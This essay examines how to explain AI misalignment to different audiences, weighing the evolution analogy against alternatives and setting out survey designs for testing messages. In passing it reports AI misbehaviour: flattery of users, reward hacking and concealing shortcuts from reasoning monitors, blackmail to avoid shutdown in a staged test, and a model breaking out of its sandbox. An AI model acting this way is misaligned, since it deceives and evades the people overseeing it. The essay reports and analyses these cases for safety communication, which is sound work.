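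They found that metaphors made speakers seem slightly more dynamic, with a correlation of 0.06, but had no detectable effect on how competent or honest they seemed. Speakers therefore shouldn't expect to gain trust merely by using a vivid comparison. The finding is weaker evidence about whether the natural selection analogy could reduce trust, because it is an average across ordinary metaphors, and this analogy assumes evolution, which part of the audience rejects on religious grounds.

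Most of this research concerns figures of speech, such as describing the euro crisis as a war with "casualties". The evolution analogy is a longer argument, with premises that listeners can dispute. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is more relevant because it separates metaphors in individual words from metaphors in the logic of a whole message, such as news coverage that treats an election as a race without using the word. Across 91 studies with 34,783 participants, metaphors in the logic of a message had larger effects. This slightly favours the analogy, although political news coverage is very different from an argument about neural networks.

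The best-known experiments on metaphor have not replicated consistently. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report about crime in an invented city. When the report called crime a "beast", more readers proposed policing and punishment, and when it called crime a "virus", more proposed social reform. Gerard Steen and two colleagues ran four further experiments in 2014, adding a version without a metaphor, and found no such effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky later reported finding the effect again after they revised the answer choices. Brugman and her co-authors left the original study out of their meta-analysis because it had no version without a metaphor, so it could not show whether either metaphor worked better than plain language.

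Persuasion experiments typically find small average effects, with wide variation around them. The same wording can help in one experiment and backfire in the next, even when researchers specify the conditions in which it should work. A speaker who knows that metaphors help on average still doesn't know whether a particular one will help with a particular audience.

### A rough estimate for the evolution analogy

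These results allow a calculation of how much harm the analogy would have to do among doubters to cancel its benefits elsewhere. Assume that it has the average effect of a metaphor, a gain of seven persuaded people per 100, among everyone except those who hold the creationist view. In a room of 100 American adults with 37 creationists, as in Gallup's poll, the gain among the other 63 would be

63 × 0.07 ≈ 4.4 people

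The analogy would then do more harm than good if it put off more than 4.4 of the 37 creationists, or about 12%. Among 100 Republicans, of whom 55 are creationists, the gain would be about 3.2 people, and putting off 6% of the creationists would cancel it.

For comparison, the article about an "anti-science virus" that the Cultural Cognition Project tested lowered confidence in vaccine advice by 9 percentage points in the group it affected most. That article was openly contemptuous, so a polite use of the analogy would probably do less harm. The figures measure different things and can't be compared exactly, but they suggest that the analogy is more likely to help than harm with a national audience and could easily do either with a conservative one. With either audience, the expected difference is a few people in a hundred.

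Every AI study described here that compared arguments had too few readers to reliably detect a difference that small. A researcher comparing two versions of a text needs about 1,600 readers to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.07. AI Impacts had about 90 readers for any two of its texts, and Field had about 44.

The calculation also favors the analogy because the meta-analyses compare metaphors with literal language. The gain of seven is therefore an advantage over using no comparison. A speaker who drops human evolution can use a different comparison, as Soares did with his crabs, and would presumably keep most of that gain. Compared with an equally vivid example that nobody in the audience disputes, the evolution analogy may have no advantage to offset the people it loses.

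## Other ways to explain the same risk

A speaker who drops the human evolution analogy needs another example of a process that rewards outward results but produces a creature that wants something else, and keeps wanting it when conditions change. Many popular substitutes describe a different problem. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and even his food did. He would have been safe if he had worded the wish better. His story illustrates outer misalignment, where someone chooses the wrong objective. It leaves out the possibility that training on the right objective could still produce the wrong desires.

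A quick way to sort the examples is to ask whether better wording would have prevented the trouble. A speaker also needs to know what listeners must already believe, what wrong ideas they may take away, and whether the example changes minds. Based on research on metaphors, the starting estimate for every comparison is the same: it would persuade about seven more people in every 100 than plain language would. Anyone who prefers one comparison because it seems more persuasive needs further evidence.

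### Breeding animals

For generations, shepherds bred from the dogs that gathered sheep best, and the resulting collies like to chase and circle things that move. This gathers the sheep on a hill farm, but in a town a collie may circle children in the park or run after cars. The shepherds could only choose which dogs had puppies, so better wording would not have helped them.

The sheepdog analogy keeps nearly all of the original point. The shepherd corresponds to the AI company, the farm to training, the love of chasing to a proxy goal, and the town to new conditions. The case is real, and listeners can check it for themselves. In one respect it improves on the human evolution analogy, because shepherds had actual goals. A speaker doesn't have to explain that "evolution's goal" is a figure of speech or address the dispute over whether selection ever had a fixed target. Shepherds also chose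 the work their dogs did, much as developers choose the text and tasks they train a model on.

To follow the dog-breeding analogy, listeners need only accept that puppies take after their parents. Someone who believes that God created humans in their present form can accept that, because breeding collies involves neither human ancestors nor a new species.

The main danger of comparing AI training to dog breeding is that it will reassure listeners. Most people like dogs, and Boudry and Friederich used dog breeding to show that selection can make animals meek. A speaker can reply that people had thousands of years to correct their mistakes with dogs and stayed in charge throughout. A dog's affection for its owner is also narrow, so a dog with the power to rearrange the world might fill it with long walks and attentive owners without finding out what the owners wanted.

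The breeding analogy also encourages the mistaken belief that AI training works by mutation and survival. Unlike a dog's genes, a language model can hold an idea such as "what people want from a pet" and explain it at length. Optimists can argue that developers can therefore try to tie a model's behaviour to the idea itself, which breeders never could. Understanding an idea doesn't make a system act on it, but because of this difference the collie example, like human evolution, supports only the weak claim that a system's goals may differ from the intended ones.

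Soares's razor crabs were an invented breeding example, but his Harvard talk contained too much else to show what they contributed.

### A designer who is surprised

Byrnes suggested another substitute in the forum thread where a commenter had asked why anyone would choose such a controversial example. He imagined a designer called Ev who sets out, 100,000 years ago, to build humans with high inclusive genetic fitness. Ev gives them a brain that can learn, then decides what will feel good and what will feel bad. She sensibly makes injuries painful and sweet food pleasant, especially to someone hungry. She watches her humans on the savannah, adjusts the design, and then leaves them alone.

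Today, many humans avoid walking under ladders and care where Jupiter is in the sky. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger Ev gave them. They satisfy the urge she gave them to explore their surroundings by playing video games indoors. Ev wrote all of their original drives, but she could not have predicted this in any detail.

In Byrnes's version, Ev stands for the programmers, learning within a lifetime for training, and adults for finished AI systems. This answers the objection that natural selection shaped brains only indirectly. It also changes the point slightly. Ev wanted people to be well fed but chose to make sweetness feel good, so the appeal of sucralose comes from a mistake in her specification. The superstitions are better examples of inner misalignment, since her design included nothing about ladders or Jupiter.

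People don't have to believe in evolution to follow an openly invented story. But a designer who builds humans and fails to foresee what they will want may sound like a mocking portrait of God, and 100,000 years is ten times too long for a creationist. A speaker could keep the plot and replace the humans. Suppose a toy company builds robot pets that enjoy the sound of children laughing, so that they will play with children. Some of the pets discover that recordings of laughter are easier to get. No one will take offence at this story, but because it never happened, it isn't evidence that such things do happen.

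The story also depends on Ev leaving her humans alone, whereas developers test and retrain their systems. Byrnes included this step because he expects AI systems will eventually act and invent new technology without people approving each decision. A listener who doubts that will find the story less worrying.

### Learning within a lifetime

Several critics of the evolution analogy, including Barnett and his co-authors, prefer to compare AI training to raising a child, which most people have seen go slightly wrong.

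Suppose a family teaches a toddler to run and hug Grandpa, who has a white beard. The family praises the right thing every time, but in a supermarket the toddler runs to a stranger with a white beard. This example makes the same point as the red door in the imaginary maze, without involving a machine. It clearly illustrates inner misalignment, because better praise for the same hugs would not have helped. The toddler needed more varied experience, which is also one of the remedies developers try.

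Training a pet shows a less innocent problem. A woman scolds her dog whenever she finds it on the sofa. The dog may learn to stay off the sofa, or to stay off only while she is at home. Either lesson spares it the scolding, and she can't tell which one it has learned until she comes back early. Her feedback is partly at fault because it covers only what she sees, so the example, like many real cases in AI, falls somewhere between inner and outer misalignment.

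People can accept these examples whatever they believe about human origins. Their weakness is that toddlers grow out of such mistakes and most children become decent adults. Someone told that training an AI resembles raising a child may conclude that an AI will turn out well if its developers treat it kindly.

Comparing AI training to raising a child can make alignment look either easier or harder than it is. Children are born with a capacity for affection that AI systems don't inherit. But parents can't choose what a child's brain finds rewarding, so bullying or lying can feel good to children whatever their parents do. Developers set an AI system's rewards, and could in principle reward better behaviour than evolution or upbringing ever has.

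### Tests, targets and wishes

Some of the most familiar examples come from schools and workplaces. A school that wants pupils to understand mathematics judges its teachers by exam results, and the teachers drill pupils on old exam papers. The American bank Wells Fargo gave its staff steep sales targets, and they opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. Listeners only need to believe that people respond to incentives, which hardly anybody disputes.

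Both examples illustrate badly specified goals. The bank wanted loyal customers but paid for new accounts. Its staff already wanted job security when they were hired, and the targets didn't give them any new desires. A listener will reasonably conclude that the solution is a better target, which is correct for part of the AI problem. But a speaker who then warns that an AI could have goals of its own hasn't explained how it would get them. The exam example will also lead some audiences to argue about schools.

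The stories of King Midas and the literal-minded genie both warn about wishes being granted too literally, and chatbots have made the genie less believable. People who use modern AI models daily know that the models usually work out what they mean, such as that "something light for dinner" refers to a light meal. They may therefore dismiss a warning about machines that take every word literally. Neither story shows that a system could understand a request and still pursue something else. In Islam, jinn are real beings, so a Muslim audience may not take the genie simply as an illustration.

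In the best-known version of the Jewish legend of the golem, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague shapes a man out of clay and brings it to life to protect the city's Jews. In some tellings the golem becomes violent, and the rabbi has to remove the holy name that animates it. The legend illustrates the loss of control and the need for an off switch, and it suits audiences whose churches already teach that people must keep authority over what they make. But it doesn't explain why the golem turns on people. In versions where the golem obeys too literally, the story is another example of a badly specified goal. Listeners may also picture a strong, stupid monster, whereas the worry about AI is mostly about intelligence.

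### The child who inherits a company

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra 2021) compares developers to someone hiring a person more capable than themselves. In the version retold in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire an adult to run the company and make the decisions a parent would make. Many people apply, for all sorts of reasons, and there are no references to check, so the child has to rely on interviews or work trials.

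The trial helps less than one might expect. It can weed out incompetent applicants, but competent ones with bad intentions know what the child hopes to see. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants want to look after the child, 80 want the money, and all of them are clever enough to do well for a week. They all pass, so the child's chance of choosing one of the 20 stays at 20%.

This comparison keeps one important part of the original point, that outward performance does not reveal what someone wants. It also adds a judge who is much less capable than the candidates, which the human evolution analogy lacks. Cold Takes uses the comparison partly for this reason, noting that nobody has experience dealing with something vastly more capable than humans.

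However, applicants arrive with their motives already formed, while an AI's goals, if it has any, form during training. The story explains why a bad choice would be hard to notice, but the only reason it gives to expect bad candidates is the money. It may also lead listeners to think of AI systems as swindlers. Listeners must already accept that an AI can have motives, which many of the machine-learning experts in Field's survey did not.

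### Flattery and goblins

Writers can also explain the risk without an analogy, by describing what AI models have done. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, and the company believed that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

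Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good and the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. Like a bad pay scheme, this example shows a company rewarding the wrong thing without noticing, but a model that flatters because flattery earned approval has learned what the company rewarded.

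A stranger case is closer to the sugar example. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published in April 2026, the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors involving creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the company's audit found that the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them in 76.2% of the datasets.

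The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* gives figures for how concentrated the habit was. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. Compared with other responses, the number of mentions per response was higher by a factor of

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

But the other third of the mentions came from settings where nobody had rewarded them. OpenAI explained that later training can spread a habit beyond the setting where it was rewarded, especially when developers reuse a model's answers as training data. The company withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward.

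Training rewarded a model's mentions of goblins because they went along with a playful style, and the model later mentioned goblins where they served no purpose. A listener can understand this in under a minute without knowing any biology, and the story is funny and blames nobody. It is also very mild, and a sceptic can fairly say that a habit of speech is very different from a goal. The case supports the claim that training can teach something nobody intended, but a speaker still has to argue that the same could happen with something that matters.

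### A penalty on the wrong thing

Google reported a more serious case in October 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to catch cheating, including reward hacking. For example, a coding model asked to fix a program may instead change the test that the program keeps failing. In one small training run that did not contribute to any released Google model, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

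The model wrote about shortcuts less but seems to have taken more of them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the answers that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly level, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

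To see what these percentages mean together, suppose that the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that shortcuts increased by the same 26% as the suspicious features. The number it took without mention would rise from 112 to

1,260 × 0.364 ≈ 459

or about four times as many. The number it did mention would fall from 888 to 801, which is only about 10%. The 61% refers to how often certain words appeared, so a speaker should not present it as a 61% fall in honesty.

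The example of the woman with the sofa introduces this result well because in both cases punishment applied only to what somebody could see. Neither case requires a plan to deceive. Gradient descent made the punished words less likely, and it could do that without the model intending to hide anything. "The penalty removed the evidence and left the cheating" is an accurate summary, and it is alarming enough without the stronger claim that the AI learned to lie.

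Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) treats the accident as a warning to developers and gives it as a reason why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the model Google released, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit such behaviour, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

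Developers may also be slow to discover what a model can conceal. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum comments that quotes Google's figures, that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over what appears in its written reasoning than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for such control did not yet exist.

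### The blackmail test and its repair

The best-known example of AI misbehaviour comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In an invented scenario, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team said the point of the experiment was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is no reason to doubt what the models did, but an audience may feel tricked if it learns only later that Anthropic staged the scene, so a speaker should say so at the start. Unstaged events avoid this problem. One of them, an OpenAI model's escape from its sandbox, impressed the focus groups run by Engagious.

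Blackmail is also a poor illustration of the mechanism in the evolution analogy. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for it. Anthropic's training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, it might have spread from training in other skills, or the safety training might have had gaps. They concluded that gaps were largely responsible. Safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and had not covered situations where the model acts on its own. Without guidance, the model apparently fell back on the text it had first learned from, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

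On this account, the model was continuing a story about an AI in the way such stories usually go, not pursuing a proxy goal that rewards had given it. A speaker who presents blackmail as the AI version of contraception is therefore probably wrong about the cause. The case still supports the broader claim that companies can release models without knowing how they will act in unfamiliar situations.

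Kutasov and colleagues then tried to fix the problem, and both sides of the argument can cite their results. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. But training on situations like the test did not improve the model's results in separate, broader audits. Someone who uses the evolution analogy would expect this, since the training taught the model to behave well in familiar conditions and little more.

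The researchers got much better results by training a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. The AI in these conversations faces no temptation and takes no action, but the training still reduced misbehaviour in the tests to almost nothing. It used one twenty-eighth as much text as the large set of direct examples, and the model also did better in the broader audit. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

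These results count against the strong claim that training cannot give AI systems the values their developers intend. Natural selection could not explain to organisms why descendants mattered, but developers can give a model reasons as well as examples. In these experiments, the reasons carried over to situations that looked quite different. An informed listener may raise this, so a speaker who cites the blackmail should also cite the training that fixed it.

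Kutasov and colleagues did not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training tasks that encourage it. They experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and their tests covered a finite list of dangers, so they could not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They wrote that aligning superintelligent AI remains an unsolved problem.

### From present models to future ones

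In each of these cases, people could study and correct the model. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days and removed the reward for goblins. Google noticed its mistake. A listener could reasonably conclude that AI companies make errors and then fix them, as other industries do. The cases are also a biased sample, because a company can report only the misbehaviour it has found.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes current models favourably but expresses great concern about future ones. It argues that alignment would be relatively easy if developers only had to train away faults they can easily detect, such as reward hacking and blackmail, but that the problem may be harder than that. Describing only detectable faults gives an audience no reason to share this concern.

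Human evolution shows how a problem can stay hidden until capability grows, because an observer would have seen nothing wrong until people could invent contraception and sweeteners. The collie and the toddler in the supermarket don't show this, since collies never became more capable than shepherds and the toddler will not outwit the family. Whatever its other faults, human evolution is one of the few real examples of a process whose product became able to escape its effects, and a speaker who drops it loses that illustration.

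Other examples can replace the natural selection analogy in explaining how a bad goal could stay hidden. In Cotra's example, a child must judge adults who are already more capable than the child. Another example is rulers who respected the law until they controlled the army and the courts. Most audiences already believe that good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of good behaviour without it, and this example requires no theory of human origins. However, a ruler may have been ambitious from the beginning, so the example doesn't explain how training could produce a bad goal.

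Observed cases also go out of date. By late 2026, a talk that relies on GPT-4o's flattery is about a model several generations old, and someone in the audience will say that the company fixed the problem long ago. The natural selection analogy's example of sugar and sucralose will still be usable in ten years.

### The alternatives compared

In the last column of the table, "general" means that the estimate rests on research into metaphors about other subjects.

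| Explanation | What it keeps | What listeners must believe | How it can mislead | Evidence that it persuades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collies bred to herd | Nearly everything except growing ability | Puppies take after their parents | Dogs turned out well; training looks like breeding | General; crabs formed part of Soares's Harvard talk |
| Ev the designer | Unforeseen desires; partly a badly specified goal | Nothing, as the story is invented | Mocks God to some ears; no testing or retraining | General |
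| Toddler and bearded stranger | Inner misalignment | Nothing unusual | Children grow out of it | General |
| Dog on the sofa | Feedback reaches only visible behaviour | Nothing unusual | Suggests deliberate deceit | General |
| Exams and sales targets | Badly specified goal only | People respond to incentives | A better target seems to solve everything | General |
| Midas and the genie | Badly specified goal only | Nothing, as fiction | AI seems too literal to understand people | General |
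| Golem | Loss of control, with no cause | Nothing, as legend | AI seems strong and stupid | General |
| Child hiring adults | Hidden motives; a less capable judge | AI can have motives | AI systems seem like swindlers | General |
| Ruler who gains power | Good behaviour that ends with supervision | Power changes what people do | Ambition came before power | A similar text did well in the AI Impacts polls, within chance |
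| ChatGPT's flattery | Badly specified goal, in a real product | The company's account | The company fixed it | Another real incident did well in focus groups |
| Goblins | A rewarded habit that spread | The company's account | The risk seems trivial | Same focus groups |
| Google's misplaced penalty | Training changed what people could see | The company's account | Suggests deliberate lying | Same focus groups |
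| Blackmail test | Surprising behaviour in a new situation | A staged test can be informative | Probably has a different cause from the analogy | Anthropic meant it to persuade; results unmeasured here |

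## How to draft and test a message for a given audience

With no experiment that compares the evolution analogy with its alternatives, a speaker has to choose by judgement and then test the choice. The work goes in this order:

1. Write the claim in one sentence, and decide which result matters most: understanding, belief, priority, support for a policy, or trust.
2. Find out what the audience believes about human origins and about AI.
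3. Choose an explanation whose premises that audience accepts.
4. Write a draft that takes about half a minute to read aloud.
5. Check every factual statement in it.
6. Test it, first on a few people for understanding and then in an experiment.
7. Revise one thing at a time, and test again on new people.

Testing can reveal flaws in a sensible plan. Engagious expected that a script could earn credibility by starting with present-day worries and then introduce catastrophic risks. Its researchers did not realize that listeners would also need to hear about a real incident until they played the script for them.

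### One claim, four passages

Suppose the claim is the weak one, that training can give an AI goals its makers did not intend, and the speaker mainly wants people to understand it. The four passages here are illustrations, and nobody has tested them. This one is for a general audience that accepts evolution:

> Humans evolved a taste for sugar because ancestors who liked it were more likely to survive and have children. Today we can buy sweeteners with almost no calories, and we like those too. Something similar could happen with AI. Training rewards an AI for what it does, so it may pursue something that earned rewards in training, even when its makers want something else.

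For a church group, the speaker could ask the organiser what members tend to think, or put a question on the sign-up form. A show of hands would force people to declare themselves in front of their friends. The answers will probably be mixed, since most American evangelicals choose God-guided evolution when a poll offers it. Some listeners may therefore reject the premise, while others accept it but think God intended human desires. Breeding avoids both problems:

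> Shepherds bred collies by choosing the dogs that were best at gathering sheep. This produced dogs that love to chase, and in town a collie may chase cars. Something similar could happen with AI. Training rewards an AI for what it does, so it may end up pursuing something that earned rewards in training but isn't what its makers want. The people who build it are still responsible for what it does.

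The sentence about training is the same as before, so the claim has not changed. The new last sentence connects the problem to what the Vatican and many Southern Baptists already teach about responsibility for machines. Speakers should include that sentence only if they believe it.

A legislator's staff will want to know what has happened and what the law could do about it:

> In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into another company's systems to score better. One possible reason is that training rewards an AI for what it does, so it may end up pursuing something that earned rewards in training, even when its makers want something else. California and New York require a report only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

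The reporting thresholds come from *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article that also explains why they matter to a legislator. OpenAI disclosed the incident though no law required it to. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that the governor signed a weaker one after companies lobbied. Naming a specific rule should also help with conservative staff, because conservatives in the focus groups were more receptive to particular measures than to the idea of "more regulation".

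Checking the facts led to the wording "one possible reason." When Booth wrote, the public did not know what instructions the models had received or how long they had run, so the evidence did not support saying that training caused the break-in. Before using the passage, a speaker should look for OpenAI's later findings and check that neither state has amended its law.

Machine learning engineers already accept the weak claim in principle, and many dislike arguments by comparison. They need the mechanism in their own terms, with a measurement:

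> Training scores a model only on its outputs on the training distribution, so a model that scores well may have learned an objective its developers did not intend. The difference between the two objectives may appear only under distribution shift. In one small run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

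Engineers call conditions unlike those in training "distribution shift." The Google result shows that a penalty changed what the model disclosed, but it doesn't show that the model had acquired a goal. An engineer will notice this, so the speaker should point it out first.

This version also avoids saying that an AI "wants" anything. The reason is accuracy rather than persuasion, since such wording seems to matter little to the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages about AI, written either with or without words that attribute human traits to it. On most questions, they found evidence that the wording had little or no effect on readers' views.

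Before running any experiment, the speaker should ask five or ten people from each audience to read the passage and explain it in their own words. If two of them say that AI systems will breed, or that dogs turned out fine, the passage needs another sentence.

### A survey experiment with four groups

A survey company recruits a national sample and randomly assigns each person to one of four passages. One uses human evolution, another uses selective breeding, and another describes the OpenAI incident. The control passage is about AI but not its goals, and could describe how musicians use AI. All four are the same length and are attributed to the same invented speaker, "a researcher who studies AI".

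The evolution and breeding passages should differ only in their opening example, so the breeding passage leaves out its sentence about responsibility. Comparing the groups that read them shows whether the human evolution example has drawbacks that a similar example would not. Comparing each group with the control group shows whether its passage works at all. The incident passage also offers evidence about AI and names a company, so if it did best, we could not tell which difference mattered.

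| Result | Example question |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | Which of these four statements best describes what researchers mean by AI misalignment? |
| Belief | How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that training will give an advanced AI a goal its makers did not intend? |
| Priority | Where would you rank this problem in a list that includes jobs, wars and health care? |
| Policy support | Should the law make AI companies report every case in which an AI breaks out of a test? |
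| Trust | How honest is this speaker, how competent, and how respectful of people like you? |

The wrong answers to the comprehension question should be likely misreadings, such as that AI systems will want offspring or that they take badly worded orders too literally. The control group answers it too, which shows how many people get it right without seeing the message. Everyone answers all the questions again about four weeks later, because a change that disappears within a month is of little use to a campaign.

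The control group is essential even when researchers ask for people's views before and after they read the message. Hou and colleagues had 97 people read articles warning of AI's dangers. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, while the results on loss of human control were inconclusive. But the questions about testing and loss of control differed before and after, which could have caused part of any change in the answers. Asking the same questions both times and subtracting the control group's change removes that doubt.

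Their study also shows a mistake to avoid, which is dropping people for poor comprehension. They excluded everyone who scored below 7 out of 9 on a reading test taken after each article. Among people who read about language models, this removed 25 of 200 in one group and 38 of 200 in the other, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. PoliSciData, summarising work by Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, lists dropping people based on something measured after the treatment as a common error that can bias results. When testing a message, a passage that confuses people has failed, and dropping the confused readers would hide that.

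### When to ask about evolution

The same reasoning applies to the question about human origins. Suppose each group of 1,000 people includes 390 creationists, and the evolution passage annoys 30 undecided people into giving the creationist answer. If the question comes after the passage, those 30 will be counted as creationists. The passage will then look worse among creationists than it is, and better among everyone else, because its most irritated readers have changed category.

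Asking immediately before the passage creates a different problem, because someone who has just said in a survey that God created humans may take the next sentence about evolution as a challenge. People at a talk aren't asked that question first. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analysed this trade-off in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* and noted evidence that some effects of an earlier question last for weeks. They also described experiments in which asking just beforehand and asking in an earlier survey gave similar results, but warned against assuming that this holds for every topic.

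The safest plan is therefore to ask the question about origins in a first survey about a month earlier, among several questions on unrelated subjects. Some people will not return for the second survey, and *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* warns researchers to account for this loss. Because these people leave before being assigned a passage, their absence does not unbalance the groups. If there is money for only one survey, the question can go near the start and the passage near the end. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026), which covers five surveys with 15,159 people, suggests that putting the passage late would do little harm.

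The first survey can also ask for people's views on AI. Accounting for these earlier answers removes much of the random variation between people. If the earlier and later answers correlate at *r*, the experiment needs only (1 − *r*²) times as many participants, or about half as many at a correlation of 0.7. However, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated three experiments of this type on three samples each, and in all nine cases the measured effect was smaller, typically by about a quarter, when people had answered the question beforehand. Detecting an effect a quarter smaller takes 1.8 times as many people, which cancels nearly all of the reduction in sample size at a correlation of 0.7 but leaves a good part of it at 0.8 or above. Jordan and colleagues still recommend the design for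 most purposes.

Even a well-timed question cannot show that belief about evolution causes creationists to respond differently, because they also differ from other people in religion, party and education. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (Bansak, 2017) covers what researchers must assume and adjust for before drawing that conclusion. A speaker who only wants to know whether to use the analogy with creationists does not need to identify the cause.

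### How many people the experiment needs

Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none, according to a guide from Wharton (2021). To achieve both, the true effect has to be 2.8 times the standard error, which is the estimate's typical error due to chance. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5%, and 0.84, for the 80%.

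Effect sizes are easiest to compare in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 points. An effect of 0.1 is sensible to plan for here, because the average advantage of a metaphor over plain language is about 0.14 and the difference between two analogies is probably smaller.

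With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/*n*). Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

For *d* = 0.1, each of the four groups needs 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people, for a total of about 6,280. If a third of them skip the follow-up a month later, the experiment has to start with about 9,400.

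Whether the analogy works less well on creationists is a much harder question. The researcher has to estimate the effect among creationists, estimate it again among everyone else, and subtract, and the errors in both estimates add up. If *p* is the share of creationists and *D* is the difference between the two effects, the total number of people in two groups, such as evolution and control, is

*N* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (*p* × (1 − *p*) × *D*²)

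With Research Co.'s figure of 39% creationists and a difference of 0.1, the required sample is 31.36 / (0.39 × 0.61 × 0.01), or about 13,200 people. With Pew Research Center's 17%, it is about 22,200, so even the wording of the question about origins affects the budget.

An experiment with 1,570 people in each of those two groups would have about a 28% chance of detecting the difference between creationists and others. The statistician Andrew Gelman worked out a less favourable case in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). If the effects in two equal subgroups differ by half the size of the main effect, a study with 80% power to detect the main effect has 10% power to detect the difference. Among the few such studies that find a significant difference, the average estimate is more than three times too large.

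People often try to avoid this arithmetic by testing each subgroup separately. If they find a significant gain among people who accept evolution but not among creationists, they conclude that the analogy works only on the first group. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls this bad reasoning. There are fewer creationists, so a gain of the same size in both groups could easily be significant only in the larger one.

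Small polls can't settle either question. With 45 readers per text, as in the main AI Impacts poll, the smallest effect a researcher could reliably detect is

2.8 × √(2/45) ≈ 0.59 standard deviations

or about six times the effect expected here. Any result that did reach significance would have to be at least 0.41, four times the true effect. Real differences between subgroups can be hard to see even when they are enormous. Blackwell and colleagues re-examined an experiment on campaign speeches about land in Kenya, where such speeches seemed to sway people who felt insecure about their land 25 to 50 percentage points more than others. With 375 people in total, that difference was statistically significant only when all of them were in the analysis.

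Large surveys are less expensive than they may seem. Participants in Hou and colleagues' study earned about $26 an hour on average. At that rate, paying participants for a ten-minute survey would cost roughly $27,000 for 6,280 people and $58,000 for 13,200, plus the survey company's fees and the cost of the other rounds. A team that can't afford this can still test comprehension. If half of readers understand one version and 80% understand another, about 36 people per version are enough to detect the difference.

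### Signs that a message has failed

A campaigner should judge a passage by how much it changes readers' belief compared with a control group. If the control passage raises belief as much as the argument does, the argument has had no effect. The AI Impacts polls showed that readers calling a passage compelling is not enough to show that it persuades them.

An average can conceal opposite reactions. Suppose the evolution passage raises belief by 4 points among the 61% who are not creationists and lowers it by 6 points among the 39% who are. The average change is

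(0.61 × 4) − (0.39 × 6) = 0.1 points

which looks like a passage that nobody noticed. A difference of 10 points between the two groups is large enough for the main experiment to detect, so the researcher should always check, having said beforehand which subgroups to examine. Trust deserves the same check.

The worst outcome is that readers become more convinced of the risk of misalignment but understand it less, which a campaign could mistake for success. For example, readers might worry more because they now think that AI systems will breed and fight for survival. A passage should have to pass a comprehension test before anyone measures how persuasive it is.

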